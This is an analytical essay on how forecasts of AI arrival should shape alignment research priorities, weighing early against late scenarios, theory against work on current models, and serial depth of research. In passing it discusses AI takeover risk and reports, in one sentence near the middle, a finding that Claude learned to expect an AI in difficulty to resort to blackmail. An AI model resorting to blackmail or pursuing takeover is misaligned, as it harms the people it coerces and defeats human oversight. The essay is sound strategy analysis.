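The argument starts from how little anyone knows about the difficulty of alignment. Suppose it could take anywhere from 10 to 1 million researcher-years, with the true figure equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. There are five such steps, so completing each one adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 takes 900 more, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 90,000 more for the same 20-point gain.

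The chance of success with total work *x* is then

P(x) = ln(x/10) / ln(100,000)

and one more researcher-year adds

dP/dx = 1 / (x · ln 100,000)

That comes to 0.087 percentage points if the total is 100 researcher-years, and a tenth of that if the total is 1,000. So the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total. The width of the range of possible difficulty matters much less. If you thought one problem's difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude and another's only three, the comparison between them would change by a factor of two.

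Cotton-Barratt's "direct-value" model applies this to both scenarios. For a scenario X, p(X) is its probability, and r(X) is the total relevant work, past and future, that people will have done on it by the time AI arrives. The last ingredient, n(X), is how useful an hour of work is now compared with an hour when AI is nearly here. It accounts for what Ord calls nearsightedness: we see poorly what a distant problem will need, so early work on it often misses. An extra unit of work today is worth

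v(X) ∝ p(X) · n(X) / r(X)

and dividing the value for soon (S) by the value for later (L) gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The resources term is upside down because work is worth more where there is less of it.

### The 2015 estimates

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The median probability ratio was 0.22, which corresponds to an 18% chance of "soon" against 82% for "later". The median nearsightedness ratio was 1.5, and the median respondent expected the later problem to receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying,

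0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. Before weighting by probability, the early scenario's leverage was 15 times as high. That is not far from Christiano's figure of 10, but both figures rely on diminishing returns, so they aren't independent evidence.

The direct-value model assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially, and someone who raises today's total by 1% keeps it 1% higher forever. With logarithmic returns, a 1% boost adds the same chance of success whether AI arrives in 5 years or in 50. All that matters is how big a share of the existing total one unit of work represents,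 so

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where h(X) is the work that people have already done on X. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable.

He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He took them as weak support for shifting effort towards early scenarios, and as stronger support for the more modest claim that neither scenario is several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other. An unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than a typical opportunity in the other.

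The estimates come from few people and vary widely. Eight people gave a probability ratio after a discussion, and their answers ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. Only five answered each of the other questions, without discussing them. Their nearsightedness ratios ranged from 0.5 to 3, their ratios of total work from 1.4 to 30, and their ratios of past work from 1 to 10. In the direct-value model, combining the lowest answers gives 0.12, which clearly favors later work, and combining the highest gives 153. Perhaps no respondent gave either combination of answers, but Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion.

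He also pointed out that uncertainty about r should be handled by averaging 1/r rather than r, because value depends on 1/r. Suppose the later problem is equally likely to get 10 times or 100 times as much work as the early one. The average of r is 55, but averaging 1/r gives an effective ratio of about 18. The possibility that the later problem gets little work matters more than the possibility that it gets a lot. So the more uncertain people are about how much work a later scenario will get, the less they should discount work on it today.

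#### How much depends on the logarithm

Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the result depends considerably on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If success grew with the square root of total effort instead, a tenfold difference in effort would change the value of extra work by a factor of only 3.2. The result would then be 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or just over 1, eliminating the early scenario's advantage. With no diminishing returns at all, work aimed at a later arrival would be worth three times as much as work aimed at an early one.

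On one view, early work has very little leverage. The logarithmic curve assumes that the amount of work people can do before an early arrival falls within the range of possible difficulty. Someone who is confident that alignment needs far more work than people can do in five years should think that an extra hour in the five-year case achieves almost nothing. MIRI's researchers were near this position when they argued with Christiano. For them, neglectedness is no reason to work on the early case, because extra work would achieve almost nothing even if few others were doing it.

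### The same models with today's forecasts

The probability ratio is the easiest number to update. Holding everything else at the 2015 medians, the models give these results:

| p(S)/p(L) | Chance of an early arrival | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (2015 median) | 18% | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 3 |

If there is an even chance of an early arrival, early work is the better choice under both models. The probability of an early arrival above which early work is better is about 6% in the direct-value model and 25% in the growth model.

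Ord's distribution can produce either of the newer rows, depending on the cut-off. He puts about a one-in-five chance on the next five years, so a cut-off there gives a ratio of 0.25, while one at his median, 2038, gives a ratio of 1. But the other terms can't stay fixed when the cut-off moves, because they were estimated for a comparison of 20 years with the following 50.

"Soon" also meant something different in 2015. Ord's Forethought essay says that short timelines used to mean 10 to 20 years, while many people now regarded as having long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" scenario ran until 2035. Kokotajlo's forecast from March 2026 put 63% on arrival before January 2033, which gives a ratio of at least 1.7, the highest answer anyone gave in 2015. Lifland and colleagues report that in August Halstead gave 60% to an automated coder by January 2030 and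 80% by January 2035, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. An automated coder is a lower bar than human-level AI at everything, but the forecast shows how much of the probability now falls in the period that counted as "soon" in 2015.

Most people choosing projects today therefore want a comparison with a nearer cut-off, such as 5 years against 20. The ratio of total work by those dates depends mainly on how fast the field grows. If cumulative work grows at a constant annual rate *g*, the total by year 20 is (1 + g)^15 times the total by year 5. That is about 4 times at 10% a year, 28 at 25% and 156 at 40%. By one count, the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, which is 40% a year. That rate can't last long, since another 20 years of it would take the field past 900,000 people. The 2015 figure of 10 is near the lower end of this range,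 but the range is too wide to tell us much.

Growth also makes the early scenario less neglected, because much of the newer work concerns current models and so counts more towards an early arrival than a late one. If the amount of work on the early scenario rose fivefold and nothing else changed, the direct-value model's 3.3 would fall to 0.66.

Ord thinks something like this may have happened. In January 2026, Tremlett asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can, for subjects to debate (*Propose a debate topic*, 2026). Ord suggested that the community gives too little weight to longer timelines, and wrote that its hedge against early AI was by now "more of a full-on bet". In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected the opposite bias. He thought people would avoid preparing for an early arrival because they would probably look silly afterwards,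 and because it is hard to ask anyone to spend 20 years on something that will very likely seem a waste.

Nearsightedness has probably moved the other way. In 2015 nobody could study the direct predecessors of human-level AI, but if it arrives soon, researchers are already using them. A project tied to today's paradigm can be much less useful if human-level AI arrives later. At the slower replacement rate used earlier, 0.1 a year, the project's results have a 78% chance of still applying in two and a half years and a 22% chance in 15. That is a ratio of 3.5, compared with the 2015 median of 1.5.

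### What the future is worth if nobody loses control

The analysis so far treats successful alignment as equally valuable whenever it happens. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill dropped that assumption in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, and they think that likelihood depends on when advanced AI arrives.

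They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, the end of 2035 and the end of 2045. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale from 0 (as bad as takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). If some action raises these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, its benefit is

(P₁ − P₀)·K₀ + P₁·(K₁ − K₀)

The left-hand part is "takeover impact", the reduction in risk multiplied by K₀, what the future would have been worth anyway. The right-hand part is "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better in worlds without a takeover, for instance by preventing a coup. Alignment research counts mostly as takeover impact, so its leverage depends on how much it can reduce risk and how large K₀ is.

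To estimate K₀, each author multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on no takeover and on the previous steps going well.

| Step | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold some power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
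| They reflect well and can strike deals with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Both put the highest value on 2035. It beats 2027 by a factor of 1.29 on Taylor's figures and 1.54 on MacAskill's, and it beats 2045 by 1.93 and 1.58. (Taylor's four estimates for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, which would lower her 1.93 to about 1.75.)

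Taylor's estimates of the risk of concentrated power depend on when AI research is automated. If it is automated in 2027, she thinks the US has an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and that a coup follows in 22% of those cases. China has a 10% chance of such a lead, and power then ends up with fewer than 20 people about half the time. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 24%. For 2045, she lowers the risk of a US coup to 7% but raises China's chance of a decisive lead to 50%.

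Forethought attributes the problems with early dates to extreme concentration of power, and those with late dates to the growing influence of authoritarian governments. In the table, though, the two rows about values and reflection account for more of the difference. Those rows reflect some of the same worries, since a group of 100 rulers is less likely than a broad public to include anyone with good enough values. Taylor and MacAskill also reach similar results for different reasons. Most of Taylor's drop between 2035 and 2045 comes from worse reflection, because she fears that AI-generated ideas will corrupt people's values, while most of MacAskill's comes from worse values among those in power.

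They don't ask anyone to rely on these numbers, several of which they call "illegible guesses". Before the exercise, they had expected longer timelines to come out ahead. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They want readers to keep the idea that the calculation should include the value of the future.

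#### Researchers and funders

Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in a 2035 scenario should therefore aim at 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there, before allowing for how likely each date is. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. With so little time, talent is scarce, and nobody can train newcomers fast enough to replace them.

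For funders, they focus instead on scenarios closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Money can also grow in the meantime. A later arrival probably comes with a slower takeoff, which would give funders more time to pay for human-level AI researchers under human control. Unlike human staff, these systems would all be equally skilled, and funders could run as many as they could pay for.

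Their split resembles the difference between Cotton-Barratt's two models. A donor can save this year's money for 2035, which a researcher can't do with this year's hours. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. If the total work on takeover grew at that rate from 2027 to 2035, it would become 2.1 to 6 times larger, and with logarithmic returns an hour of work would have 2.1 to 6 times as much effect on risk in the earlier scenario. For the researcher, that outweighs the later scenario's better future, which is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. If the donor's money earns 7% a year, each dollar becomes 1.7 dollars over those eight years. Multiplying by the better future gives a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 in favor of waiting, compared with 2.1 to 6 in favor of spending early. The donor's choice is then close if the field grows slowly, and the difficulty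 of spending quickly could decide it.

For people trying to improve the "trajectory" of a future without takeover, the note tentatively suggests focusing on an arrival in 2045. Society is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare, so their work is less likely to be wasted.

The advice to researchers has become dated quickly, because in December 2026 a scenario that ends in 2027 leaves only about a year. Only work that could produce useful results within months suits that scenario. But it is too early to drop it. In August, Lifland and colleagues calculated that an automated coder, a step short of fully automated research, would arrive in mid-2027 if AI kept progressing at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

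### Objections to the note

One reader asked why anyone should expect the US to lose its lead if AI comes later, and complained that the note gave little explanation for such an important premise. The reasons it does give are that China may learn to make advanced chips itself, that a later burst of AI progress would depend more on producing chips in bulk, and that China may be better at expanding industrial production.

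Optimists about the US position share part of this view. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of American sanctions stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict. The paper accepts that China would be in a strong position if AI doesn't start rapidly improving itself until the 2030s.

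The premise may matter less than it seems, at least in Taylor's first row. If China's chance of a decisive lead stayed at 10% for all three dates and the US's chance changed to make up the difference, the 2035 future would still be worth about 1.6 times the 2045 one, compared with 1.75 times on her own figures. China also affects her estimates for values and reflection, but she doesn't give the numbers needed to remove its effect.

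Another premise, that later arrival means a slower takeoff, is open to a serious objection. The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more computing hardware will exist, and the more likely it is that the AI will come from a new insight instead of steady improvement. A new method running on a huge stock of chips could improve very suddenly. Taylor and MacAskill expect a late takeoff to be slower because whatever slows progress before the threshold should also slow it afterwards, and because the quickest feedback loops, those that need only better software, probably come first. Their reasoning fits a late arrival through slow progress with current methods, but it fits much less well if the delay happens because those methods fail and something else replaces them.

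Some readers agreed with the note's direction. One commented on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, that the community significantly under-prioritises medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social biases.

Two months later, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the fullest case for the other side in a response to Ord. He accepted much of Ord's argument for broad timelines but thought that most people should still focus on short ones, partly because of their probability. He put perhaps 25% on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, partly because they are neglected. His other reasons were that it is easier to design something for a world that has changed less, that there is more risk to reduce in riskier worlds, and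 that people think more clearly about problems that feel near and concrete.

Greenblatt and the note mostly agree on risk, since Taylor and MacAskill also expect takeover to be more likely if AI comes early. They differ on how heavily to weigh the value of the future against that greater risk. Greenblatt said the counterargument he found most sympathetic was that a large share of effort should go to improving futures without takeover, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. He disagreed with both claims, though he was very uncertain.

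Ord also agrees that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared, according to the summary of a July interview in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026). But he objects to telling everyone to choose projects with quick results. If a project takes five years, the chance that AI arrives first might cut its expected value by a fifth or even a half, but that hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 times as much good as a quicker one. In his March essay, he endorsed weighting early arrival "somewhat more" than its raw probability, which is cautious compared with the 15-fold leverage in Cotton-Barratt's medians.

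### From early scenarios to current models

Leverage can change the choice between a project tied to current models and a general theory, even for someone with long timelines. In the invented example, that person gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2 years, 30% in 7 and 60% in 20, and the paradigm replacement rate is 0.1 a year. Without a correction for leverage, theory is the better choice if its payoff is more than 1.1 times the tied project's. The correction makes the value of a finished project inversely proportional to the total alignment work done by the time AI arrives. If that total grows by 10% a year, theory's payoff must be more than 2.8 times the tied project's. At 25% a year, the threshold is 7.5 times, almost exactly what it was for someone with short timelines before any correction.

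This calculation uses the direct-value model, whose main weakness is that it ignores the people a project may draw into the subject. Early work in a new field sometimes has this effect. If a theory project does, the growth model describes it better and most of the correction disappears. The calculation also treats all alignment work as one category. If most of the field studies current models, an extra theorist adds to a much smaller body of work, and diminishing returns become a reason to do theory.

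Greenblatt claims that, for most kinds of work, including policy, efforts explicitly focused on short timelines transfer pretty well to longer ones, and that transfer in the other direction tends to look worse. For alignment research, the claim is doubtful wherever a result depends on details of language models, because a late arrival gives developers so much time to replace those models. It is more convincing for skills, experimental habits and the research community itself. When work aimed at a late arrival doesn't transfer to an early one, the reason is usually that the theory isn't finished, since a completed theory of powerful agents would also apply to an early AI.

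Taylor and MacAskill also suggest that today's methods might be unusually safe. Pretraining on human text gives current models a deep understanding of human values, which later training can build on. An AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would lack that understanding, and teaching it human goals looks much harder. If AI arrives early, it will probably come from the current, safer paradigm, which should make takeover less likely on short timelines than it would otherwise be. Taylor and MacAskill still think the overall risk is lower on longer timelines, because society will have more time, knowledge and resources.

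If current models are relatively easy to align, research on them is more likely to succeed, but less of the total danger comes from them. The worst cases would be late ones, in which developers have moved to systems that never learned from human writing and results about language models are least likely to apply. A safe current paradigm would therefore be an argument for working on general theory, but it is unclear how safe the current paradigm is. Pretraining teaches a model about human values. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about Claude, it also taught Claude to expect that an AI in a difficult situation resorts to blackmail.

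## How much time does general theory need, and when do timelines stop mattering?

In the invented example, theory did better on long timelines because researchers had a 50% chance of finishing it in twenty years and only a 2% chance in two. A larger field could also finish it sooner if the work can be split among many people. But if each step has to wait for the one before, hiring doesn't help, and researchers have to start early.

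### Ord's case for doing some work early and some late

Toby Ord weighed these considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He asked which kinds of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) people should do early and which they should leave until later.

The main reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will matter. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that AI wasn't the most important risk, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers might also have done it more easily with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research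 done later.

Other work is worth more early on. Course setting, Ord's term for correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction, is better done sooner. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree, helps for longer at the start of a career. Growth compounds, and he thought an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord's remaining reason for starting early was serial depth, the number of steps that people must do one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth is up, no matter how many builders there are, and deep research might be similar. Ord was less certain about this than about anything else on his list. The business examples he knew suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

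So the essay supports general theory only in part. Nearsightedness counts heavily against early work on particular systems. Someone studying the neural networks of 2014, for example, was working three years before the transformer. General theory avoids that mistake, but it can still address the wrong risk or answer a question that later researchers would answer more easily. Ord advised spending the early years building general-purpose resources, such as money, influence and a larger community, and doing most direct research later. He made exceptions for early research that shows which risks are credible, earns academic respect or helps with recruitment, but he valued it for those side effects. Serial depth is the only reason to do theory early for its results.

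In 2014, Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years. His own median is now 2038, for a more demanding definition of AI, so about half of that wait has passed. He had expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from recruiting and course setting to building flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. On that schedule, direct research, theoretical or not, should get a much larger share of the effort now than it did in 2014.

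### Research that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued in 2022 that alignment has great serial depth, meaning that much of the work has to be done in sequence. He was answering researchers who admit that their work makes AI more capable but say it helps alignment even more. Their argument resembles differential technological development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Soares thought most such work did more harm than good because it used up time that alignment needed.

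In his toy model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if humanity gets all 900 years of the divisible work in exchange.

Forty people could finish everything in this model in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 doing five short pieces each. Four thousand people would also need 25 years. To be more realistic, Soares supposed that only a tenth of researchers do the short pieces correctly, and only half the time, so those pieces would need 720 people instead of 36. That is still fewer than the roughly 1,100 people who worked in the field in 2025. If the model were right, the field would already be big enough, and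 only more time would help.

Soares's rule of thumb is that the closer research is to observing how modern systems behave, the easier it is to divide among people, because many can observe at once. Work that needs the right concepts for thinking about minds or optimisation is mostly serial. This roughly matches the division between work on current models and general theory, though much alignment research falls in between.

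Drawing on the history of science, he doubted that anyone could produce something like general relativity without withdrawing for several years to rebuild the relevant concepts. He also thought that technical fields often build on subtly bad ideas until a new generation has learned the field well enough to see the problem and is young enough to find another approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, no matter how many people care about it by then. He added that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research programmes, so quadrupling a team doesn't cut the time to a quarter.

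One reader pointed out that running more separate programmes can still help. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, the best of 20 attempts will probably be much better than the best of five. In a simulation the reader once ran, the expected quality of the best attempt rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Each attempt would still need its minimum number of years, so Soares's point about time still holds.

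Another objection was that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up a lot when a country assigns many more people to it in wartime. A defender replied that this was no coincidence, since nobody yet understood alignment well enough to turn it into an engineering problem.

#### What serial depth implies about when to start

Ord's business examples suggest starting a couple of years ahead, and Soares's toy model suggests 25. Neither figure is a measurement of alignment research, and the choice between them makes a huge difference. But a long chain of steps doesn't always make it urgent to begin. If a piece of theory takes L years, waiting a year to start matters only if AI arrives during the extra year. With T as the number of years until arrival, the chance of finishing in time falls by

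P(L < T ≤ L + 1)

Under Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution, with the probability spread evenly within each presidential term, waiting a year to start a five-year piece of theory lowers the chance of finishing it in time by about 9 percentage points. The drop is about 3 points for an eight-year piece, and probably less than 1 for one of Soares's 25-year pieces, because it was unlikely to be finished in time anyway.

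The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 25-year piece of theory a much better chance of being finished before AGI. Their median answers imply roughly a 60% chance that AGI won't exist by 2050, but starting a year later lowers the chance of finishing in time by only about 1.3 percentage points. Long timelines make it possible to finish slow theory, but they don't make starting it especially urgent. Starting soon matters most for theory that would take about as long as you think is left before AGI.

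### Does theory have to wait for capable models?

An alignment researcher who replied to Soares thought that little of the field's existing work had to be done in sequence. Much of the conceptual research seemed confused to this researcher, and likely to benefit from real systems that could plan or show agency. Without such systems, it was extremely hard to tell true progress from ideas that were compelling but false. If this is right, theory is slow partly because theorists have too little to study, and waiting for better models might save time.

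Someone else answered that this was a criticism of the research done so far and showed little about the research alignment needs. Conceptual work is hard to divide among researchers because a lead researcher's intuitions are difficult to pass on. Well-chosen toy problems, such as small networks that people can fully reverse-engineer, might also supply some of the missing feedback. Both sides accepted the 2019 work on learned optimisation as one example of good theory that hadn't needed capable models. It explained how training could produce a network that pursues a goal of its own.

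Interpretability provides some evidence that it can be worth waiting for a model above some level of capability. Another participant noted that the internal features of shallow image networks trained on handwritten digits aren't interpretable, while those of deep networks trained on a large collection of photographs mostly are. A theorist who had only the shallow networks might reasonably have concluded that image networks have no interpretable features. The disagreement is over how much of the remaining time to spend getting a sufficiently capable model.

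People still disagree about what such models can teach. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues for experiments because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trying things, often through crude hacks, and progress in alignment probably will too. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* concedes that the pessimists' case is almost purely theoretical while their critics have experiments, but argues that the two sides are talking about different subjects. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* takes a position between these two, describing interpretability of today's systems as an important foundation for a possible future science of artificial minds.

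The reply to Soares was a better reason for delay in 2022 than it is now. Developers have since built models that plan and act as agents, so theorists can study them without another year's delay. That removes one cause of slow progress, though nobody knows how many steps remain. The record of deep learning is also weaker evidence about alignment than about capabilities, because engineers can see when a network fails to recognise a cat but may not see when it has learned the wrong goal.

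### Wentworth's 18 months and five years

John Wentworth has spent years on general theory and shares much of Soares's view that the field lacks the right concepts. But he concluded in 2022 that AI timelines hardly matter to the choice of research. He argued that, at any given time, developers would need about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best available alignment idea. He thought the real figure was probably under six months and added the rest because people underestimate how long projects take. As long as AI takeoff is more than 18 months away, he argued, researchers should keep looking for better ideas and deeper understanding, through theory or experiment.

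When a reader asked where the 18 months came from, he said that relatively complicated software projects generally take that long. If one takes longer, he said, the engineers have either run into an unsolved research problem or have bad managers.

He set a second threshold of about five years for training. A brilliant young recruit may need three to five years of study before making important progress, while someone more experienced can contribute immediately but may have little room to improve. He thought the field should invest heavily in the recruit if AGI is more than five years away.

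Beyond that, he thought the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years doesn't matter for most strategic decisions, though it may matter a great deal for humanity's chances of survival. He said the most ambitious schemes, such as buying up the chip companies, might be slightly more appealing if AGI is 10 years away than if it is 30. These thresholds depend on how long the work takes. Asked what he would do if putting an idea into practice took five years, he said he would care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100.

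The reasoning is clearer in *The Plan*, Wentworth's 2021 account of his research programme. His median timeline for AGI was then 10 to 15 years. He thought people were too confused about agency for trial and error to bring them meaningfully closer to an aligned AGI, just as improving the range of gliders won't get anyone to the moon. So he wanted to clear up as much confusion as possible and, if time ran short, "slap something together" from whatever he understood by then. If AGI were only two years away, he would probably spend a few more months making his algorithms efficient, then mainly apply them to interpretability.

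### Shared subproblems

This strategy works only if theory is useful before it is complete. Wentworth thinks good foundational work meets that condition because it solves subproblems that are obstacles to many approaches, so each solution helps several of them immediately.

His main example is abstraction, meaning how a mind compresses a complicated world into concepts such as "tree" or "car". In a box of gas, the molecules collide chaotically, and any small uncertainty about their motion soon grows until almost all the detailed information is useless for prediction. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all do best to summarise the gas with those quantities, however their minds work.

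If much of the world is like this, different minds should converge on similar concepts, which Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A theory of those concepts would help both someone looking for a human idea inside a neural network and someone trying to define what an agent is. That breadth partly addresses Ord's worry about nearsightedness, because if a result helps many approaches, you don't have to know in advance which of them will succeed.

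The worked example counted a theory as worthless until somebody finished it. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that theorists can expect 10% of the full benefit after 2 years, 35% after 7 and 70% after 20. On the short timeline, theory's full benefit then needs to be 3.5 times as large as the tied project's for theory to be the better choice, instead of 7.6 times. On the long timeline, it needs to be only 0.7 times as large, instead of 1.1 times. The gap between the two timelines narrows from a factor of 7 to a factor of 5, so timelines still matter quite a lot. About half of the remaining gap comes from developers replacing the training paradigm, which Wentworth regards as a separate question from timelines.

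His own results offer some evidence on whether the benefits come early. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and he expected the field to have a workable paradigm within about five years. In *The Plan 2022 Update*, he reported that theory was moving considerably faster than he had expected but that putting it into practice was slower, which he saw as a possible sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. Two attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had basically failed, though a more limited version had worked quite well on an image-generating network.

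In *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth called "natural latents", a mathematical treatment of the summaries that different minds should share, a major foothold and said he was searching for the next one. One of his two approaches is now to train networks on real-world data and look for concepts that recur across different designs. Wentworth works on a general theory of agency, but he now treats trained networks as a source of evidence, much as Soares's critics recommended.

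One reader of the update thought progress looked slow by Wentworth's own standards, since he had estimated in 2024 that he needed to be three to four times as productive to be basically on track. Another found the work interesting but guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts. The five years Wentworth allowed for finding a paradigm end this month, and a year ago he still described the search as wide open. One small research programme is too little evidence to settle whether theory in general produces useful results along the way, but it suggests that those results can take longer than a well-informed theorist expects.

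### Ideas that are worth starting only if there is time

A commenter on Wentworth's post, sudo, thought that many alignment ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. Work on defining agency might achieve nothing for years and then a great deal, while better ways of confining an AI could be ready soon but might gain only a few weeks. Sudo compared this with self-driving cars, where special road markings and hand-written rules quickly give you an impressive demonstration, but you would develop a learned model to solve the general problem. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux. He doubted that the slower kind of work was on the right path at all unless it solved a shared subproblem, because otherwise he didn't expect it to generalise.

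Suppose one approach produces a unit of useful understanding every year, while a slower one produces nothing for eight years and then four units a year. Work on both stops 18 months before AI arrives, to leave time to implement the results. If AI is 10 years away, the steady approach yields 8.5 units and the slow one yields 2. If it is 30 years away, they yield 28.5 and 82. The slow approach yields more if AI is more than about 12 years away. In this example, the difference between 10 years and 30 changes which approach is better, but the difference between 30 and 100 doesn't, so Wentworth would be wrong about the nearer dates and right about the distant ones.

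Jacob Cannell, another commenter, put the cut-off at about 10 years. He argued that the most abstract contributions to a technology come first and engineers make the last ones. For example, others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers experimented with early flying machines. In his view, if AGI is less than 10 years away, most of the key theory behind it already exists, and starting a research career that produces nothing for five years is probably unwise. If AGI is less than five years away, he suggested becoming more of a research engineer. Wentworth, by contrast, thinks a new idea can still influence a design as late as 18 months before takeoff. That may be right for a method that developers can add to an existing system, but it looks optimistic for one that would make them build the system differently.

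Nathan Helm-Burger replied at greater length in *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* (2022). He mostly accepted Wentworth's premises but rejected the conclusion, because he thought AGI might be only five years away. He expected it in about 15 years if AI assistance stayed weak, and in perhaps five if AI began to speed up its own improvement while still needing large training runs. He also considered a more sudden scenario, in which an AI would modify itself without more large training runs and could be beyond control within a month or two. He gave this roughly a 5% chance of happening within five years, and perhaps another 10% in the five years after that. On these estimates, mentoring new researchers and any approach that needs many hours of work in sequence had a lower expected value than Wentworth's rule suggested.

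The sudden case is bad for work on current models too. Helm-Burger thought it would most likely come from outside mainstream machine learning, perhaps from a design copied from the brain. He warned alignment researchers not to assume that they had 10 years or that they would face systems much like today's. He favored a secure environment for testing dangerous AI, which people could build quickly and use for many designs.

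### The thresholds in December 2026

Wentworth's condition for caring about timelines was a "nontrivial probability" of takeoff within 18 months. In 2022, he said that most people who estimated timelines were very confident nothing would happen that soon. Eighteen months from now is June 2028, and in November, Lifland and colleagues put a 35 to 65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. These forecasts easily meet Wentworth's condition, though a deliberate slowdown would presumably lower the probabilities.

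To see how high the probability has to be, let *p* be the chance that AI arrives within 18 months. Implementing the best current idea is then a better use of the period than further research if

p × I > (1 − p) × R

where *I* is the value of a finished implementation if AI arrives in that time, and *R* is the value of the same effort on research if AI comes later. The forecasts below concern different events, and the figures for the expert panel spread its probability evenly over the years to 2039, which probably makes them too high for the early years.

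| Forecast | Chance by mid-2028 | Chance by end of 2031 | Implement now if I is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 35–65% | Higher | 0.5 to 1.9 times R |
| Toby Ord | Under 10% | Just over 20% | At least 9 times R |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | About 2% | About 7% | About 50 times R |

Under Wentworth's rule, someone who trusts the first row should now put a good part of the work into applying what researchers already understand. In practice that means applying it to language models, since developers are unlikely to have replaced them by mid-2028. Wentworth's plan for his last two years was similar, because interpretability would have meant working on whatever networks existed at the time. Someone who trusts the panel should, by the same rule, still favor foundational research. Todd's scoring of recent forecasts suggests that the panel's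 dates are too late, but they would have to be far too late for the 18-month threshold to apply.

Wentworth's own forecast now looks weaker too. In late 2024, in a passage that a reader quoted under *The Plan 2025 Update*, he wrote that if the new reasoning models could lead to AI that improves itself, AI might reach that point in two to three years. He guessed, with little confidence, that the excitement about these models was overblown. In that case, AGI was about 10 years away, and interest and funding would probably collapse within a year or so. Two years later, neither has collapsed, which is evidence against the slower scenario.

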